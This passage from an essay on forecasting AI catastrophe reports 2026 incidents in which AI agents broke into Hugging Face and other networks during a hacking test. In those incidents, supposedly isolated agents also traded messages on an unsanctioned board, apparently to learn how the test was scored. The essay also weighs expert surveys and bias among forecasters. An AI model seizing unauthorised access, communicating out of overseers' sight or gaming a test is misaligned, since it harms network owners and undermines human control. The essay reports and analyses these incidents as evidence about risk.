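The sceptics in the collaboration said that demonstrations would persuade them more than theory, and some demonstrations came in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026) reports that AI agents built by Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI broke into hundreds of company and government networks in Australia and the United States during the year.

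The attack should weaken a sceptic's belief that people can always switch off a misbehaving AI, because nobody can stop agents without knowing what those agents are doing. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company discovered on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its agents had probably carried it out.

The attack does not meet the condition that the sceptics said would raise their estimate tenfold, because breaking into a company's servers doesn't by itself show that a model could copy itself and keep running while people tried to shut it down. The condition is also vague about how difficult it must be to avoid shutdown. Renting servers from several cloud companies, so that one copy survives if another goes down, is much easier than hiding inside a secure private data centre.

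METR thought the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test was scored, which is consistent with both views. A worried person will see instrumental convergence, since the agents sought access they had not been given because it helped with an unrelated goal. A sceptic will see a badly secured test and agents that did what their training had rewarded. These readings lead to different predictions. If the sceptic is right, better security and training should largely stop this behaviour. OpenAI had another breach in September, after tightening its controls. This counts somewhat against the sceptic, though two months is a short time to fix the problem.

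The concerned group has less to learn from the attack, because it expected something of the kind. It might even become more hopeful, because the attack killed no one, the companies published what they found, and OpenAI later paused some of its training. Public attention to AI had already led some concerned participants to lower their estimates in 2023. If enough small disasters come before a large one, and people respond to them, the large one becomes less likely.

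How far any incident should move a person follows from Bayes' rule,

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio,

where the likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the incident is if AI will eventually cause a catastrophe than if it won't. Suppose both sides agree that it is 3 for the Hugging Face attack (an invented figure). A sceptic then moves from 0.12 to 0.36 per cent, and a concerned person from 20 to 43. They have read the evidence in the same way, and the gap between them has more than doubled in percentage points. To bring the sceptic to 20 per cent, the ratio would have to be about 200.

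An event that forecasters already expect can't change their forecasts much when it happens. In the institute's 2026 survey, the median superforecaster gave a 70 per cent chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage, and the median expert gave 62 per cent. If an event has a 70 per cent chance of happening, learning that it has happened can multiply the probability of a catastrophe by at most 1/0.7, or about 1.4. The first mass-casualty accident involving AI should therefore change these forecasters' minds only a little, though it may transform public opinion.

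### Whether recorded opinions moved

The incidents have changed the public debate. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist who co-wrote a Harvard paper on AI-enabled terrorism, told the Harvard Gazette that the incidents had provoked a reckoning among the public and policymakers. It is harder to establish whether they changed experts' probability estimates.

In September 2026 AI Impacts published a new round of the researcher survey that Grace and colleagues had reported on. The median chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment had doubled from 5 to 10 per cent. The researchers had answered in December 2024, as Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) explains, so the increase was not a reaction to the incidents, which came later. The doubling also exaggerates the change, since the mean rose only from about 16 to 18 per cent. Respondents tend to choose round numbers,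 so the median can jump from 5 to 10 when the share who answer 10 or more rises just above half, and in this round it was 51 per cent.

The institute's own panel answered its questions about catastrophe between 19 May and 10 June 2026, a month before the attack, and the institute planned to devote the next round to the benefits of AI. The forecasts therefore provide a baseline for measuring the effect of the incidents, but do not measure that effect.

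A newer project may do better. Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces a dashboard on which several leading AI models estimate the risk of disasters almost in real time. According to Harford, the models put the chance that AI will kill about a billion people at under 0.5 per cent by 2030 and under 5 per cent by 2050. The dashboard opened in September, too late to record a change in July, but it can record any change after the next incident. The institute says that the best models are now nearly as accurate as superforecasters. But that accuracy was measured on questions that have resolved, so it is no better a guide to extinction than the human forecasters' record. People who suspect AI systems of hiding their aims will also hesitate to trust those systems' estimates of the danger they pose.

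### Bias among the judges

When evidence leaves so much to judgement, the interests of the people judging matter more. Lab employees earn high salaries and often own shares that would lose value if their company slowed down. They also work among colleagues who chose to work at a lab too. Expert 1 and Expert 4 in the 80,000 Hours survey worried that such surroundings change people's minds even when they haven't heard better arguments.

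Selection alone could make a lab's staff almost unanimous in approving of its work. Suppose 1,000 equally well-informed engineers are evenly divided on whether capabilities research does good. If 400 of those in favour and 50 of those against take jobs at labs, 89 per cent of the staff will approve of the work. A newcomer who treats this agreement as evidence that the research does good will be badly misled, because the agreement reflects who chose to work there.

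Surveys of outsiders also have a selection problem. AI Impacts thinks its survey probably under-represents researchers at frontier labs, because these companies now publish less at the conferences where it finds people to survey. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a forecasting exercise that recruited mainly through the social media posts and newsletter of AI Digest, a group that explains AI trends. The participants tended to be early in their careers, to expect powerful AI fairly soon and to consider catastrophe likely.

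Critics of the labs also have something to lose. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute post argued that people who work on AI safety have a strong motive to believe they are right, because they would then be among the most important people in history. The reader thought superforecasters would lose little by raising their estimates from 0.1 per cent to 2 or 3. That probably understates the pressure on superforecasters, who built their reputations on questions where dramatic predictions usually fail. But a safety researcher who came to think the danger was small might lose a career, grants and many friends.

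Conformity affects both sides. Rosenberg and colleagues found that one of the most informative cruxes for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds. They think people would more likely be assuming that their peers had learned something new than giving in to social pressure. Even so, if ten colleagues all form their opinions by watching one another, their opinions don't amount to ten independent judgements.

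A statement is better evidence of sincerity when the speaker gives something up to make it. NDTV reported in September 2026 that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned before his shares vested and warned that AI could kill everyone. It is hard to argue that he was protecting his income, though he could still be wrong. By contrast, Anthropic's warning to investors that AI could pose an "existential threat to humanity" is weak evidence of what its leaders believe, because companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Harford adds that people also make predictions to attract attention, and a company that calls its product dangerous also implies that it is powerful.

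Bias is a reason to give an opinion less weight, but it can't show that the opinion is false. It most affects broad impressions, such as whether alignment will be easy, which is also where a lab's staff and its critics differ most. It least affects experiments that other people can repeat, such as a test of whether a safety method still works after further training.

An engineer with a job offer is no more neutral than anyone else. Before she applies, she could write down her estimate of the risk and what she would conclude if METR reported that a model could copy itself and avoid shutdown. If the report came after she had joined and her estimate stayed the same, she would have to explain why she hadn't reached the conclusion she wrote down.
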